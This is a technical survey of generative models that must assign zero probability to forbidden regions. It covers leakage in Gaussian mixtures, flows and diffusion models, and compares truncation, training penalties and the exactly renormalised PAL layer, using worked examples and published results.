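# Learned probability distributions that give zero probability to forbidden regions

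## What a hard constraint on a distribution is, and why ordinary models break it

A hard constraint on a probability distribution is a condition that every possible output must meet, so any output that violates it has probability exactly zero. Such constraints arise wherever a model predicts or proposes something physical. For example, pedestrians do not walk through walls, and a robot arm cannot turn past its joint limits. These models usually output a distribution instead of a single answer, because a pedestrian at a junction may turn either way and a planner has to allow for both. Most common distributions give some probability to every region of space, including the inside of a wall.

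### Densities, regions and fit

For a continuous quantity such as a position, a model represents probability with a density, a function q(x) that is never negative and whose integral over any region equals the probability that the output falls there. The outputs that satisfy the constraint make up the allowed region C, and all other outputs make up the forbidden region. The model's violation probability e is the integral of q over the forbidden region. The hard constraint is e = 0, which Yi, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) use as the side condition of their inference problem in *Constrained Variational Inference via Safe Particle Flow*. Whether C includes its edge makes no difference, because a curve has no area and a density therefore gives it no probability. If the model takes an input, such as a pedestrian's track so far, q and e both change with the input, and the constraint has to hold for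 every input.

The standard measure of fit is the log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the model's density, averaged over data not used in training. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) scores density models of traffic scenarios this way. The score is measured in nats, and higher is better. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because switching from metres to feet shifts every model's score by the same amount. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the parameters to make this average as high as possible on the training data. This is equivalent to minimising an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from that of the data (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019, *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*).

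The shape of C determines which methods can work. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A list of linear inequalities that must all hold always defines a convex region, which is called a convex polytope if it is bounded. Joining inequalities with "or" can produce a region that is not convex. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a square that runs from −1 to 1 on both axes, minus a triangle with corners at (−0.5, −0.5), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The points (−0.9, 0) and (0.9, 0) are both in the allowed region, but their midpoint is in the triangle. A point in the allowed region must be in the square and either below the triangle's base, beyond its left side or beyond its right side. Excluding a building from a street map also makes the allowed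 region non-convex.

Conditional rules are combinations of this sort too. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses tables of real data, including one of house sales in which a house in either of two postcodes must cost more than 400,000 dollars. Some rules of this form even split the allowed region into separate pieces. Ordinary generators often break such rules. Stoian and Giunchiglia trained five generators on each of five tables and counted the synthetic rows that broke at least one rule. In 13 of the 25 cases, more than half the rows broke a rule, and on the house-sale table every row from every generator did.

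Equality constraints are a limiting case in which the allowed region has no volume. For example, the predicted charges of the atoms in a neutral molecule must sum to zero, and the vectors that satisfy this form a flat slice through space. Any ordinary density gives such a slice probability zero, so a model without special treatment violates the constraint with probability one. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2025) confirmed this for standard models in *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*. They fix it by conditioning a Gaussian on the slice, which gives another Gaussian that lies entirely within the slice and has a closed-form mean and variance. In what follows, C has positive volume.

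### How four common models leak

A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of bell curves, each with its own centre and spread. In a mixture density network, a neural network reads the input and outputs the weights, centres and spreads. Kernel density estimation, an older method, usually places one small bell curve on every data point. The formula for a bell curve contains an exponential, which is never zero, so every region with volume receives some probability whatever the parameters. If the area behind a straight wall is forbidden, a component centred two standard deviations in front of the wall still puts 2.3% of its weight behind it, and a component centred four standard deviations away puts 0.003% there. Narrower components put less weight behind the wall, but the model then needs more of them to cover the same area. The mixture density networks that Kurscheidt and colleagues trained on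 campus traffic put about 14 to 21% of their probability in forbidden regions.

A normalising flow bends one simple distribution into a complicated one. It draws a point u from a base distribution, usually a standard normal, and passes it through a learned map T that is invertible and smooth in both directions. The density of the result x = T(u) is

q(x) = p(u) / |det J(u)|, with u = T⁻¹(x),

where p is the base density and J is the matrix of T's partial derivatives, whose determinant measures how much T stretches volume around u. With a normal base, p(u) is positive and the determinant is finite. If T covers the whole space, as it does in the usual designs, q is therefore positive everywhere. A flow can follow a complicated outline more closely than a handful of bell curves can, and on the campus data its leak was about 0.6 to 1.2%. It was not zero.

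A bounded base distribution, such as a uniform distribution on a cube, would remove the tails, and a suitable T could map the cube onto a convex C. A C with holes or gaps is harder to match. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) explains that a flow can match the data perfectly only if the region where the base has mass and the region the data occupy have the same number of pieces and holes. *Variations and Relaxations of Normalizing Flows* (2023) describes the resulting smearing, in which sharp boundaries blur and density leaks past them.

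In one dimension, a continuous map T must be steep to put little probability in a forbidden gap. Suppose the data fill two intervals, half on each side of a gap of width 1. Because T is continuous, it has to cross the gap, and the leak is the probability of the base points it sends there. To keep the leak to 0.1%, T must cross the gap while u moves by only 0.0025, which means an average slope of about 400. Reducing the leak tenfold requires a slope ten times as steep, and networks with such slopes are hard to train.

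A diffusion model generates data by removing noise. Training mixes data points with Gaussian noise at randomly chosen strengths, and a network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. The original scheme also adds a little fresh noise at each step. Up to a scale factor, the network's prediction is the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data and points towards more probable values.

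Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, tested how well a diffusion model avoids regions with no data. They trained it on 50,000 points from three narrow Gaussians centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with standard deviation 0.05, and then drew 100 million samples. Some landed between the peaks, where there were no training points; the midpoint of each gap is ten standard deviations from either neighbouring peak. The true score jumps at the midpoint from pointing left to pointing right, but the network had learned a gradual change. Samples that arrive near the midpoint are therefore pushed only weakly in either direction and stay there. Fewer samples landed in the gaps with more training data, more denoising steps or a wider gap, but none of these makes the learned score jump as the true one does. *When to Lock Attention*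 (2026) applies the same explanation to video diffusion. By this account, diffusion models are most likely to fill in narrow gaps, such as a thin wall between two busy pavements.

Aithal and colleagues also found that stray samples tend to follow an unusually erratic path in the last steps. On synthetic data, a filter on that variance removed over 95% of the stray samples and kept 96% of the good ones. The filter is useful, but it still misses up to 5% of the stray samples.

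Flow matching replaces the denoising network with a velocity field. Each training example combines a noise point x₀, a data point x₁ and a time t drawn between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict x₁ − x₀ from the intermediate point (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁. To generate a sample, the model starts at a noise point and follows the learned velocities from t = 0 to t = 1 in finite steps. *PolyFlow* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes violations to two errors, both of which occur even when noise and data lie entirely in the allowed region. The first is fitting error, the difference between the learned velocity and the correct one. Near a wall, the correct velocity may run parallel to it, and a small outward error can carry the sample across. Clean training data do not prevent this. In *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026),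 a robot policy fine-tuned on 150 safety-checked demonstrations kept only 78.25% of its steps safe.

The other source is numerical integration error, which would remain even with a perfect network. If C is the unit disc and the velocity field rotates points around the centre at one radian per unit of time, the exact paths are circles that never leave the disc. But a straight step of duration h along the tangent multiplies a point's distance from the centre by √(1 + h²), so a point on the rim lands outside for every h above zero. Smaller steps reduce how far the point overshoots but require more computation. Diffusion samplers that follow a differential equation in finite steps have the same problem.

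### Truncation, and why the guarantee need not cost fit

For any density there is a simple operation that removes the leak. Truncation sets q to zero on the forbidden region and divides the rest by its integral over C, the normalising constant, which equals 1 − e:

q_C(x) = q(x) / (1 − e) for x in C, and 0 elsewhere.

Kurscheidt and colleagues build this same ratio into the last layer of a network. Its effect on fit follows in two lines. At every point of C, ln q_C(x) = ln q(x) − ln(1 − e), and the last term does not depend on x. If all the data lie in C, averaging over them gives

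log-likelihood of q_C = log-likelihood of q − ln(1 − e).

Truncation therefore raises the log-likelihood by exactly −ln(1 − e), which is positive whenever the model leaks. The gain is 0.010 nats for a leak of 1%, 0.223 for 20%, and 0.693 for 50%. For a model with inputs, the gain is the average of −ln(1 − e) over the inputs in the data. This holds for any type of model and any shape of C, so a correct hard constraint makes a model safer without worsening its fit. If the constraint is wrong and even one held-out point falls in the forbidden region, that point has density zero and the average log-likelihood is minus infinity.

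The identity also explains why training leaves leaks. For small leaks, −ln(1 − e) is almost equal to e, so a violation probability of 0.001% lowers an unconstrained model's log-likelihood by only about 0.00001 nats. Maximum likelihood therefore does almost nothing to reduce such a leak, and two models with very different leaks can have almost the same likelihood. A related problem is that a score averaged over typical data constrains rare regions only weakly. De Gelder and colleagues fitted a flow and a kernel density estimate to 2,916 recorded manoeuvres in which one car cuts in ahead of another. The flow had the better held-out log-likelihood overall, but when they used each density to estimate how often a simulated driver would crash, the kernel estimate gave a probability roughly 40 times higher. They had no ground truth to settle which was nearer.

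A small example shows how much truncation helps and how much room for improvement remains. The numbers were calculated for this report, not taken from published results. The data follow a half-normal distribution with scale 1, which is the right half of the standard bell curve, doubled in height. They could be distances from a wall at zero, so the allowed region is everything from zero upwards. With unlimited data, the best-fitting ordinary Gaussian has the same mean and standard deviation as the data.

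| Model | Mean and standard deviation of the underlying Gaussian | Probability below zero | Log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian | 0.798 and 0.603 | 9.3% | −0.913 |
| The same Gaussian, truncated after training | 0.798 and 0.603 | 0 | −0.815 |
| Gaussian trained with the truncation in place | 0 and 1 | 0 | −0.726 |

By the identity, the log-likelihood rises from the first row to the second by −ln(1 − 0.093), or 0.097. The underlying Gaussian in the third row puts half of its probability behind the wall and, without truncation, would score −1.419, far below the ordinary fit. Truncation adds ln 2, or 0.693, and produces the half-normal itself, which no density can beat on these data. Training that ignores the constraint never finds this curve, because it has to keep the Gaussian away from the wall to avoid wasting probability behind it. Truncation after training moves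 the model's mean from 0.798, which was right, to 0.908, so a better log-likelihood does not imply that every summary of the distribution improves.

The main difficulty with truncation is computing the normalising constant. In one dimension, the constant is a value of the normal distribution function, which any statistics library can compute. In many dimensions, it is an integral over an awkward region, and computing it exactly is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Training a truncated model requires recomputing the constant after every parameter update and, if the model takes inputs, for every training point. Approximating the constant makes the log-likelihood inaccurate, but the forbidden region still has exactly zero probability because truncation sets the density there to zero before rescaling.

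The simplest way to sample from q_C is to draw from q and discard any draw that lands in the forbidden region, which takes 1/(1 − e) draws per sample on average. That is 1.1 draws for the second row of the table, 2 for the third, and 1,000 if q puts 99.9% of its probability in the forbidden region.

### What sampling can certify

Drawing samples from a model cannot prove that it never violates a constraint, even if every sample satisfies it. If the model violates the constraint with probability p, the probability that N independent samples all satisfy it is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N for large N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −2.996. After N samples without a violation, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/N, which shrinks as N grows but never reaches zero.

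Kurscheidt and colleagues argue that even a violation probability of 0.001% can be harmful in applications such as autonomous driving. Lowering the bound to that level takes about 300,000 samples with no violations. With a violation rate of 0.001%, a system that acted on ten samples a second would violate its constraint about once every 2.8 hours. Ma and colleagues ran 30 episodes for each version of their robot policy. Even with no violations, that many episodes would only bound the rate at about 9.5% per episode. Counting individual steps gives a larger N but not a valid bound, because the steps of one episode depend on each other. The bound also applies only to the mix of inputs in the test, so a model that passes could still violate its constraint on a new map.

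Guaranteeing zero probability outside C requires a proof about how the model works, for instance that its density contains a factor that is zero outside C, or that every step of its sampler ends inside C. Such a proof covers untested inputs, but it depends on a correct description of C and, on a computer, holds only up to rounding. Stoian and Giunchiglia address the rounding problem by replacing a strict inequality, such as x > 0, with x ≥ ε for a small ε that the machine can represent.

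### Where a constraint can act

A designer can apply the constraint to the training loss, the density, the generating process or the finished sample. In the loss, it becomes a penalty term that grows with the violations. Adding this term requires no change to the model and often lowers e, but the trained density is still a Gaussian mixture or a flow with the same positive tails. Kurscheidt and colleagues and Yi and colleagues both point out that penalties do not guarantee that the constraint is satisfied exactly.

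Truncation acts on the density, which is then zero in the forbidden region by definition. If the integral can be computed, so can the log-likelihood, and the model can be trained on it. Diffusion and flow-matching models build their samples in steps, so a designer can instead start each sample inside C and change every step so that it cannot leave. Ma and colleagues do this for convex polytopes, where a straight line from an allowed point to the boundary cannot pass through the forbidden region.

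Post-hoc methods that act on the finished sample leave the trained model unchanged. They can discard a forbidden sample, which produces the truncated density, or move it to the nearest allowed point, which is projection. Both give a violation probability of zero, but they produce different distributions. In the half-normal example, projection would move the 9.3% of the ordinary Gaussian's probability that lies below zero to the single point zero. Li and colleagues object to this kind of correction because it minimises the distance a sample moves and ignores how probable the new point is under the model.

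## Penalising violations during training

A penalty leaves a model's density and sampler as they are and adds one term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss(θ) = −(1/N) Σ ln q_θ(xᵢ) + w · V(θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, the sum runs over the N training points, V is a measure of violation, and w is the weight on V. V can be the violation probability e itself, −ln(1 − e), or how far samples enter the forbidden region on average. Each of these is zero when e is zero and positive otherwise. Diffusion and flow-matching models usually train without computing a likelihood, so their versions of this loss replace the first term with the denoising or velocity error.

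### Allowed examples without a penalty

With w = 0, the model can learn the constraint only from the data. In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is enough when every training example is allowed. They used four tasks on a simulated robot with two six-joint arms. For each task, they set each joint's position limits to its smallest and largest angles in the demonstrations, and its speed limit to its largest change between consecutive time steps, so every demonstration satisfied the limits. They fine-tuned two pretrained policies that generate movements by flow matching: π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and Fast-WAM, which also learns during training to predict how the scene will develop. The test scenes came from the same distribution as the training scenes. The table gives the percentage of executed steps that satisfied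 every limit.

| Task | π0.5, position limits | π0.5, position and speed | Fast-WAM, position limits | Fast-WAM, position and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift pot | 83.59 | 82.85 | 15.12 | 13.68 |
| Hang mug | 64.62 | 57.38 | 39.69 | 35.24 |
| Place empty cup | 37.04 | 35.69 | 31.27 | 27.33 |
| Place shoe | 20.43 | 16.45 | 5.86 | 3.79 |
| Mean | 51.42 | 48.09 | 22.99 | 20.01 |

Fast-WAM lifted the pot in every trial even though only about 15% of its steps were inside the position limits, so task success did not reveal the violations. The test is strict because the limits fit the demonstrations as tightly as possible. Many position limits are zero to three decimal places, probably because a joint rests there, and at such a limit even the smallest fitting error counts as a violation. The percentages therefore show that clean data did not keep the arms inside the limits, but not how far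 outside they went.

Ma and colleagues propose shortening any generation step that would cross a limit so that it ends on the limit, both in training and in use. This made every step safe. When they kept the shortening but blocked its gradient during training, the success rate for placing the shoe fell from 98% to 3%.

### Penalising the probability that a rule fails

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, devised a penalty for logical rules over yes-or-no outputs. The network gives a probability pᵢ for each output. The semantic loss treats the outputs as independent, adds up the probabilities of all combinations that satisfy the rule, and takes the negative logarithm:

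semantic loss = −ln Σ (over allowed x) Π (where xᵢ = 1) pᵢ · Π (where xᵢ = 0) (1 − pᵢ).

The loss is V = −ln(1 − e), where e is the total probability of the forbidden outputs and 1 − e is that of the allowed ones. Suppose the rule is that exactly one of three outputs must be on, and the network gives them independent probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three allowed combinations then have probabilities 0.504, 0.054 and 0.024, which add up to 0.582, so the loss is −ln 0.582 = 0.541 nats. Under this rule the loss is zero only if one output has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. The sigmoid, the usual output function, approaches these values but never reaches them.

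Xu and colleagues prove that their formula is the only one, up to a scale factor, that satisfies a list of axioms. One axiom is that making a rule stricter can never lower the loss, so two ways of writing the same rule give the same penalty. This is not true of penalties based on fuzzy logic. The sum can have a huge number of terms, so they compile the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Computing the loss and its gradient then takes time proportional to the circuit's size, although for some rules the compilation is itself a hard problem.

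In one experiment, a network had to mark the edges of the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some edges missing. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 6.99% to 69.89%, and the share that were entirely correct from 5.62% to 28.51%. In another experiment, a network predicted how a person would rank four kinds of sushi from that person's ranking of six others, and the loss raised the share of valid rankings from 2.72% to 55.28%. With the loss, about 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings were still invalid.

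For continuous variables the sum becomes an integral. De Smet, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains*, present DeepSeaProbLog, a programming language in which neural networks supply the parameters of distributions and logical rules compare the resulting random variables. A rule might define good weather as either dry and above 15 degrees or humid and below freezing, since the second case means snow. The probability that a rule holds is the integral of the density over the region where it is true. For a constraint, that is the normalising constant 1 − e. DeepSeaProbLog estimates it by drawing M samples from the density and counting those that fall in the region:

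1 − e ≈ (1/M) Σ 1[xⱼ in C],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Training then adjusts the networks to bring this probability closer to a target, which for a constraint is 1.

Training needs a gradient, and a count of samples does not have a useful one. De Smet and colleagues solve this in two steps. First, they write each sample as a function of the parameters and a fixed random draw. For a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, this is x = m + s·u, where u is a standard normal draw, so the sample changes smoothly with m and s. Second, they replace the jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary with a smooth curve. For an inequality g(x) > 0, the relaxed value is 1 / (1 + exp(−β·g(x))), where β controls the steepness. With β = 10 and the rule x > 0, a point at 0.1 gets a value of about 0.73 instead of 1. They prove that the gradient becomes exact as β goes to infinity,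 under a mild integrability condition. At any finite β the gradient is biased, and at large β the estimate is noisy because only the few samples near the boundary contribute.

Kurscheidt and colleagues used DeepSeaProbLog as a comparison. They report that maximising the probability inside the allowed region often moved the peak of DeepSeaProbLog's density far from the correct place, and that 36 to 49% of its probability remained in forbidden regions on their campus maps. A DeepSeaProbLog program therefore still has to reject forbidden samples after training.

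### What a penalty does to the density

Because a Gaussian's tails never reach zero, a penalty can only shift it away from the forbidden region or make it narrower, however large the penalty's weight w is. The half-normal example, in which the data are distances from a wall at zero, shows how this worsens the fit to the data.

Suppose the Gaussian may put only 1% of its probability behind the wall. Its mean must then be 2.326 standard deviations in front of the wall, so m = k·s with k = 2.326. Substituting this into the expected log-likelihood and setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

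s² + 0.798·k·s − 1 = 0,

where 0.798 is the mean of the data. The positive solution is s = 0.436, which gives m = 1.015. Repeating the calculation for stricter limits gives the other rows below. The last column is the weight at which a penalty of w·e leads to the same fit.

| Probability below zero | Mean and standard deviation | Log-likelihood (nats) | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3% | 0.798 and 0.603 | −0.913 | 0 |
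| 1% | 1.015 and 0.436 | −1.168 | 19 |
| 0.1% | 1.096 and 0.355 | −1.680 | 250 |
| 0.001% | 1.161 and 0.272 | −2.959 | 30,000 |

Reducing the Gaussian's violation from 9.3% to 1% lowers the log-likelihood by 0.255 nats, and most of this loss comes from data near the wall. About 15.9% of the data lie within 0.2 of the wall, but the 1% Gaussian puts only 2.1% of its probability there. As the permitted violation goes to zero, the Gaussian shrinks towards a spike at 1.253 and the log-likelihood falls without limit. A mixture of many narrow components would lose much less, because its density can drop more sharply at the wall.

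Penalties and truncation also have opposite effects on the fitted parameters. By the truncation identity, the negative log-likelihood of a truncated model is that of q plus ln(1 − e), which is the penalised loss with V = −ln(1 − e) and a weight of minus one. Training with truncation therefore favours a Gaussian that extends far behind the wall, whereas a penalty moves it away from the wall. As a result, training with a penalty is a poor way to prepare a model for later truncation. Truncating the 1% Gaussian after training gives −1.158 nats, well below the −0.815 from truncating the unpenalised fit.

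### Choosing a satisfaction rate instead of a weight

The weights in the table run from 19 to 30,000, and a designer would have no way to guess them in advance. Huan, Lu and Aeron (2026), in *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation*, let the designer choose the share b of samples that must be allowed, with b below 1, and adjust the weight automatically. The underlying problem is to maximise the log-likelihood subject to 1 − e ≥ b. Their algorithm trains the velocity field with the current weight, draws samples, measures the share that falls in C, and then updates

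weight ← max(0, weight + step size × (b − measured share)).

The weight rises while the model misses the target and falls once it exceeds it.

The method needs only a yes-or-no test of whether a sample is in C, not inequalities like those DeepSeaProbLog relaxes or a distance to the boundary. To get a gradient from yes-or-no answers, Huan and colleagues train a second network on the model's generation paths to predict from a partly generated sample whether the finished one will be allowed. This prediction changes smoothly with the sample's position, so its gradient indicates how to adjust the velocity field.

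The theory starts from data that satisfy the constraint with a probability Q lower than b. Among all possible densities, the best one multiplies the data density by b/Q inside C and by (1 − b)/(1 − Q) outside. The corresponding weight is

λ* = (1 − Q)/(1 − b) − Q/b.

With Q = 96% and b = 99.5%, the required weight is about 7. It grows without limit as b approaches 100%, so when some of the data break the rule, no finite weight removes all violations, even for a perfectly flexible model.

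The main theorem states that the best solution flow matching can represent satisfies the constraint with probability at least b − E, where E shrinks to zero with the error of the learned velocity field. It assumes that Q is below b, that the minimising solutions exist, and that the model's density is positive wherever there are data. It also assumes that the true and learned velocity fields are smooth with bounded derivatives, that the weights stay bounded, and that the velocity error stays under a common bound for every weight considered. A second theorem, which covers the practical algorithm, further assumes that each round of training comes within a fixed margin of the best achievable loss and that each measurement of the satisfaction rate is exact. The velocity error and the margin are unknown for a real network, so the theorems give a reason to expect the rate to approach the target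 but do not guarantee a specific rate for a particular model. They also do not cover the case in which all the data are allowed, which Huan and colleagues studied only by experiment.

| Task | Data allowed | Ordinary flow matching | Target | Primal-dual flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares in the plane, noisy data | 96% | 96.37% | 99.5% | 99.51% |
| Ball in 20 dimensions | 100% | 90.92% | 99.75% | 99.76% |
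| Chaotic dynamics, clean data | 100% | 14.19% | 98% | 97.74% |
| Chaotic dynamics, degraded data | 39.47% | 9.82% | 90% | 90.48% |
| Fingerprint images | not stated | 72.74% | 99% | 99.28% |
| Molecules | not stated | 32.77% | 60% | 48.75% |

In the chaotic-dynamics tasks, a sample is allowed if it agrees with a numerical solver within a set tolerance. In the clean version, as in the robot experiment, training only on allowed samples did not prevent forbidden ones, and the model produced allowed samples 14% of the time. Discarding the forbidden examples from the degraded data raised the rate only to 33.24%, partly because doing so removed about 60% of the training set.

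In the ball experiment, three competing methods that use more information about the constraint produced no violations, though their samples matched the data less well. The molecule model missed its target by 11 points. Huan and colleagues note that the second network needs enough allowed samples during training, which would make the method weakest where violations are most common.

### Penalising the finished sample

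With a diffusion model, the designer also has to decide which samples to penalise. The low-compute option is to add noise to a training point, let the network denoise it in a single step, and penalise the result. *Integration Matters* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) shows why the network learns little from this. At low noise levels, a noisy training point is still close to an allowed one, so the penalty is almost zero. The points that the sampler reaches at the same noise levels often violate the constraint, and such points rarely appear in training.

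One method runs the whole sampler from pure noise during training, measures the violation of the finished sample, and passes the gradient back through every denoising step. It keeps the ordinary denoising loss so that the model stays close to the data. The method needs no formula for the boundary of C, which suits rules such as "no two vehicles may collide". But it needs a function that is zero for allowed samples and positive for forbidden ones, with a usable gradient, so a yes-or-no test is not enough. It also uses that gradient to correct samples during generation, so it is only partly a training penalty and adds some computation to every sample.

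In a simulation of ten balls in a box, the new method cut the overlap rate from the original model's 39.82% to 0.01%, while fine-tuning with the single-step penalty reduced it only to 29.15%. On recorded traffic at one merging road, the new method cut the off-road rate from 9.03% to 0.30%, compared with 8.52% for the single-step penalty. It also cut the collision rate from 0.42% to 0.00%. The best of six predictions stayed as close to the real trajectory as before, but the largest distance between the endpoints of the six predictions fell from 2.75 to 1.91. Some of the lost spread presumably came from off-road paths, but the half-normal example shows that a penalty can also remove spread that is present in the data.

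Liang and colleagues prove that, as the noise goes to zero, the correction grows without bound and the density outside the allowed region falls to zero. A real sampler takes a finite number of steps and stops at a small positive noise level, so the limit does not apply exactly to its samples.

### The case for penalties

Those who favour penalties argue first that the method has few requirements. Xu and colleagues stress that the semantic loss works with any feedforward network as an added loss term, and that it added no noticeable computation for the exactly-one rule. Huan and colleagues similarly argue that a penalty requires little knowledge of the region's geometry. Many exact methods need a convex region, a known boundary or a way to project onto C, and a scientist whose only test is an old simulation program has none of these. A penalty also moves most of the extra computation into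 training. Huan and colleagues' model generates samples with the standard procedure, whereas methods that correct a trained model usually need extra computation for every sample.

A penalty can also teach a model things that a built-in guarantee does not. The softmax function, which most classifiers use for their final layer, enforces the exactly-one rule by making the class probabilities sum to one, but it provides no training signal for unlabelled images. The semantic loss provides one by rewarding a confident choice of any class. When 100 handwritten digits were labelled and the rest were not, adding this loss raised a simple network's accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%.

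Penalties can also be used when a rule is slightly wrong, whereas a single data point outside C gives an exactly constrained model an infinite loss. Huan and colleagues avoid this by keeping b below 1, so they can train on noisy measurements or with a rule that has rare exceptions.

How much these advantages matter depends on how serious a violation is. A user can throw away a faulty fingerprint image and generate another. For robot arms, Ma and colleagues argue that a single infeasible action can be unacceptable, so a high average satisfaction rate may not be enough. At ten independent samples a second, a satisfaction rate of 99.5% still produces a violation about every 20 seconds on average.

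## An exactly renormalised density on real maps: the probabilistic algebraic layer

Training a truncated density is difficult mainly because its normalising constant changes with every parameter update and every input. Kurscheidt and colleagues showed how to compute this constant efficiently for regions with straight edges in a few dimensions. Their probabilistic algebraic layer (PAL) is the last layer of a neural network and outputs a density that is zero outside the allowed region and integrates to one inside it. PAL extends an idea from *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* to continuous outputs. The layer in that earlier paper restricts discrete predictions to those that satisfy a logical rule.

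### From a map to a density

PAL accepts any constraint that combines linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". The square with a triangle removed, for example, becomes

−1 ≤ y₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ y₂ ≤ 1 and (y₂ < −0.5 or y₂ > 2y₁ + 0.5 or y₂ > −2y₁ + 0.5),

where y₁ is the horizontal coordinate and y₂ the vertical one. The inequalities in brackets correspond to the triangle's base, left side and right side. A campus map needs one such bracket for each convex obstacle, and a building with dents needs one for each convex part.

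For an input x, the network outputs a list of numbers λ. The layer's density is

p(y | x) = q(y; λ) · 1[y in C] / I(λ),

where q is a function that is never negative and I(λ) is its integral over the allowed region C. The factor 1[y in C] is zero at every forbidden point whatever the network outputs, so the guarantee holds even before training.

For q, Kurscheidt and colleagues use polynomials because they can be integrated exactly over any bounded region with straight edges, whereas a Gaussian generally can't. Polynomials of high enough degree can also approximate any continuous density on such a region as closely as desired. Because polynomials can go negative, the layer uses a sum of several squared polynomials with positive weights. The map must have an outer edge, since the integral over the whole plane would be infinite.

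A small case shows why the constant becomes cheap. Suppose the network outputs two numbers, a and b, and q(y) = (a + b·y₂)². Expanding the square gives

I = a² · ∫1 + 2ab · ∫y₂ + b² · ∫y₂² = 3.5a² + 0.167ab + 1.292b²,

where each integral runs over the square without the triangle. The three integrals are 3.5, 0.083 and 1.292, and they depend only on the map. If a and b are both 1, the constant is 4.958. The density at (0, 0.9) is then 1.9² / 4.958 = 0.73, and the density at (0, 0), which is inside the triangle, is zero. For the next input the network outputs a different a and b, and the layer needs only a few multiplications to get the new constant.

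The normalising constant is a polynomial in the network's outputs, so its gradient is exact too. PAL can therefore be trained by ordinary maximum likelihood, without the sampling and smoothed boundaries that DeepSeaProbLog needs.

A single polynomial needs a high degree to follow a complicated traffic pattern, and Kurscheidt and colleagues had trouble training such polynomials. The integrals of high-degree terms can be very large, so a small change in one coefficient can have a large effect. To compensate, the researchers rescale the network's outputs and add a term to the loss when the logarithm of the constant exceeds 10. This term does not restrict which densities the layer can represent, because multiplying every coefficient by the same number changes q and I by the same factor.

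The experiments on the campus maps used cubic splines, which were easier to train. A spline divides an axis into equal intervals at points called knots. Between neighbouring knots, the curve is a cubic polynomial determined by its height and slope at the two ends. The layer squares one spline for each axis, multiplies the two squares, and adds up several of these products, called components. With 16 knots per axis, each component has 32 heights, 32 slopes and one weight, so ten components take 650 numbers. The public code covers only this spline version, according to Ecosyste.ms' *PAL*.

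### Computing the integrals once

A program called GASP! (GPU-Accelerated Simplicial Integrator) computes the fixed integrals. It first uses an existing solver, SAE4WMI, to split the allowed region into non-overlapping convex pieces.

A naive split treats every combination of true and false inequalities as a separate piece, so a constraint that joins N inequalities with "or" can produce up to 2^N − 1 pieces. SAE4WMI can produce only N because it can leave some inequalities undecided. The first piece contains all points that satisfy the first inequality, the second contains the points that fail the first but satisfy the second, and so on. For 20 inequalities, that is 20 pieces instead of up to 1,048,575.

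In the triangle example, this order gives a strip below the base with area 1, a piece on the left with area 1.3125, and a piece on the right with area 1.1875. The three areas add up to the allowed area of 3.5.

GASP! then finds the corners of each piece and cuts it into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. The rectangular strip and the left piece have four corners each, so they give two triangles each, and the right piece has five corners, so it gives three.

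On each simplex, GASP! applies a cubature rule, a formula that replaces an integral with a weighted sum of the function's values at certain points. The rule comes from Grundmann and Möller and is exact for all polynomials up to a chosen degree. For degree 3 on a triangle, it uses four points:

- the centre, with weight −27/48;
- one point near each corner, with weight 25/48, whose coordinates are 3/5 of that corner's plus 1/5 of each of the others'.

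Multiplying the weighted sum by the triangle's area gives the integral. The removed triangle provides a check. Its centre has height −1/6, and the other three points have heights −0.3, −0.3 and 0.1. For y₂², the weighted sum is therefore

25/48 · (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01) − 27/48 · 1/36 = 1/12.

The triangle's area is 0.5, so the integral over it is 1/24. The integral over the full square is 4/3, and subtracting 1/24 leaves 1.292, as above. This calculation has no sampling error, unlike an average over random points, but it still has rounding error, which can grow when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. To limit this, GASP! separates the positive terms from the negative ones and sorts each group before adding.

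Each simplex, point and polynomial term needs its own small calculation, and a graphics card can do many of these at once. The resulting integrals can be reused for every data point and training step until the map changes.

Kurscheidt and colleagues compared GASP! with a symbolic integrator on a 17-pointed star and a polynomial of degree 12. The symbolic integrator took 6 hours and 20 minutes, and GASP! took 19 seconds. The degree affected the running time more than the number of points did. A three-pointed star, which is a triangle, took 10 seconds at degree 12, while the 17-pointed star took 3 seconds at degree 0.

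They also generated 270 integration problems with three to five variables. GASP! solved 263 of them faster than LattE, an established exact integrator, by a factor of up to 10 to 100. Here GASP! had to start afresh on every problem.

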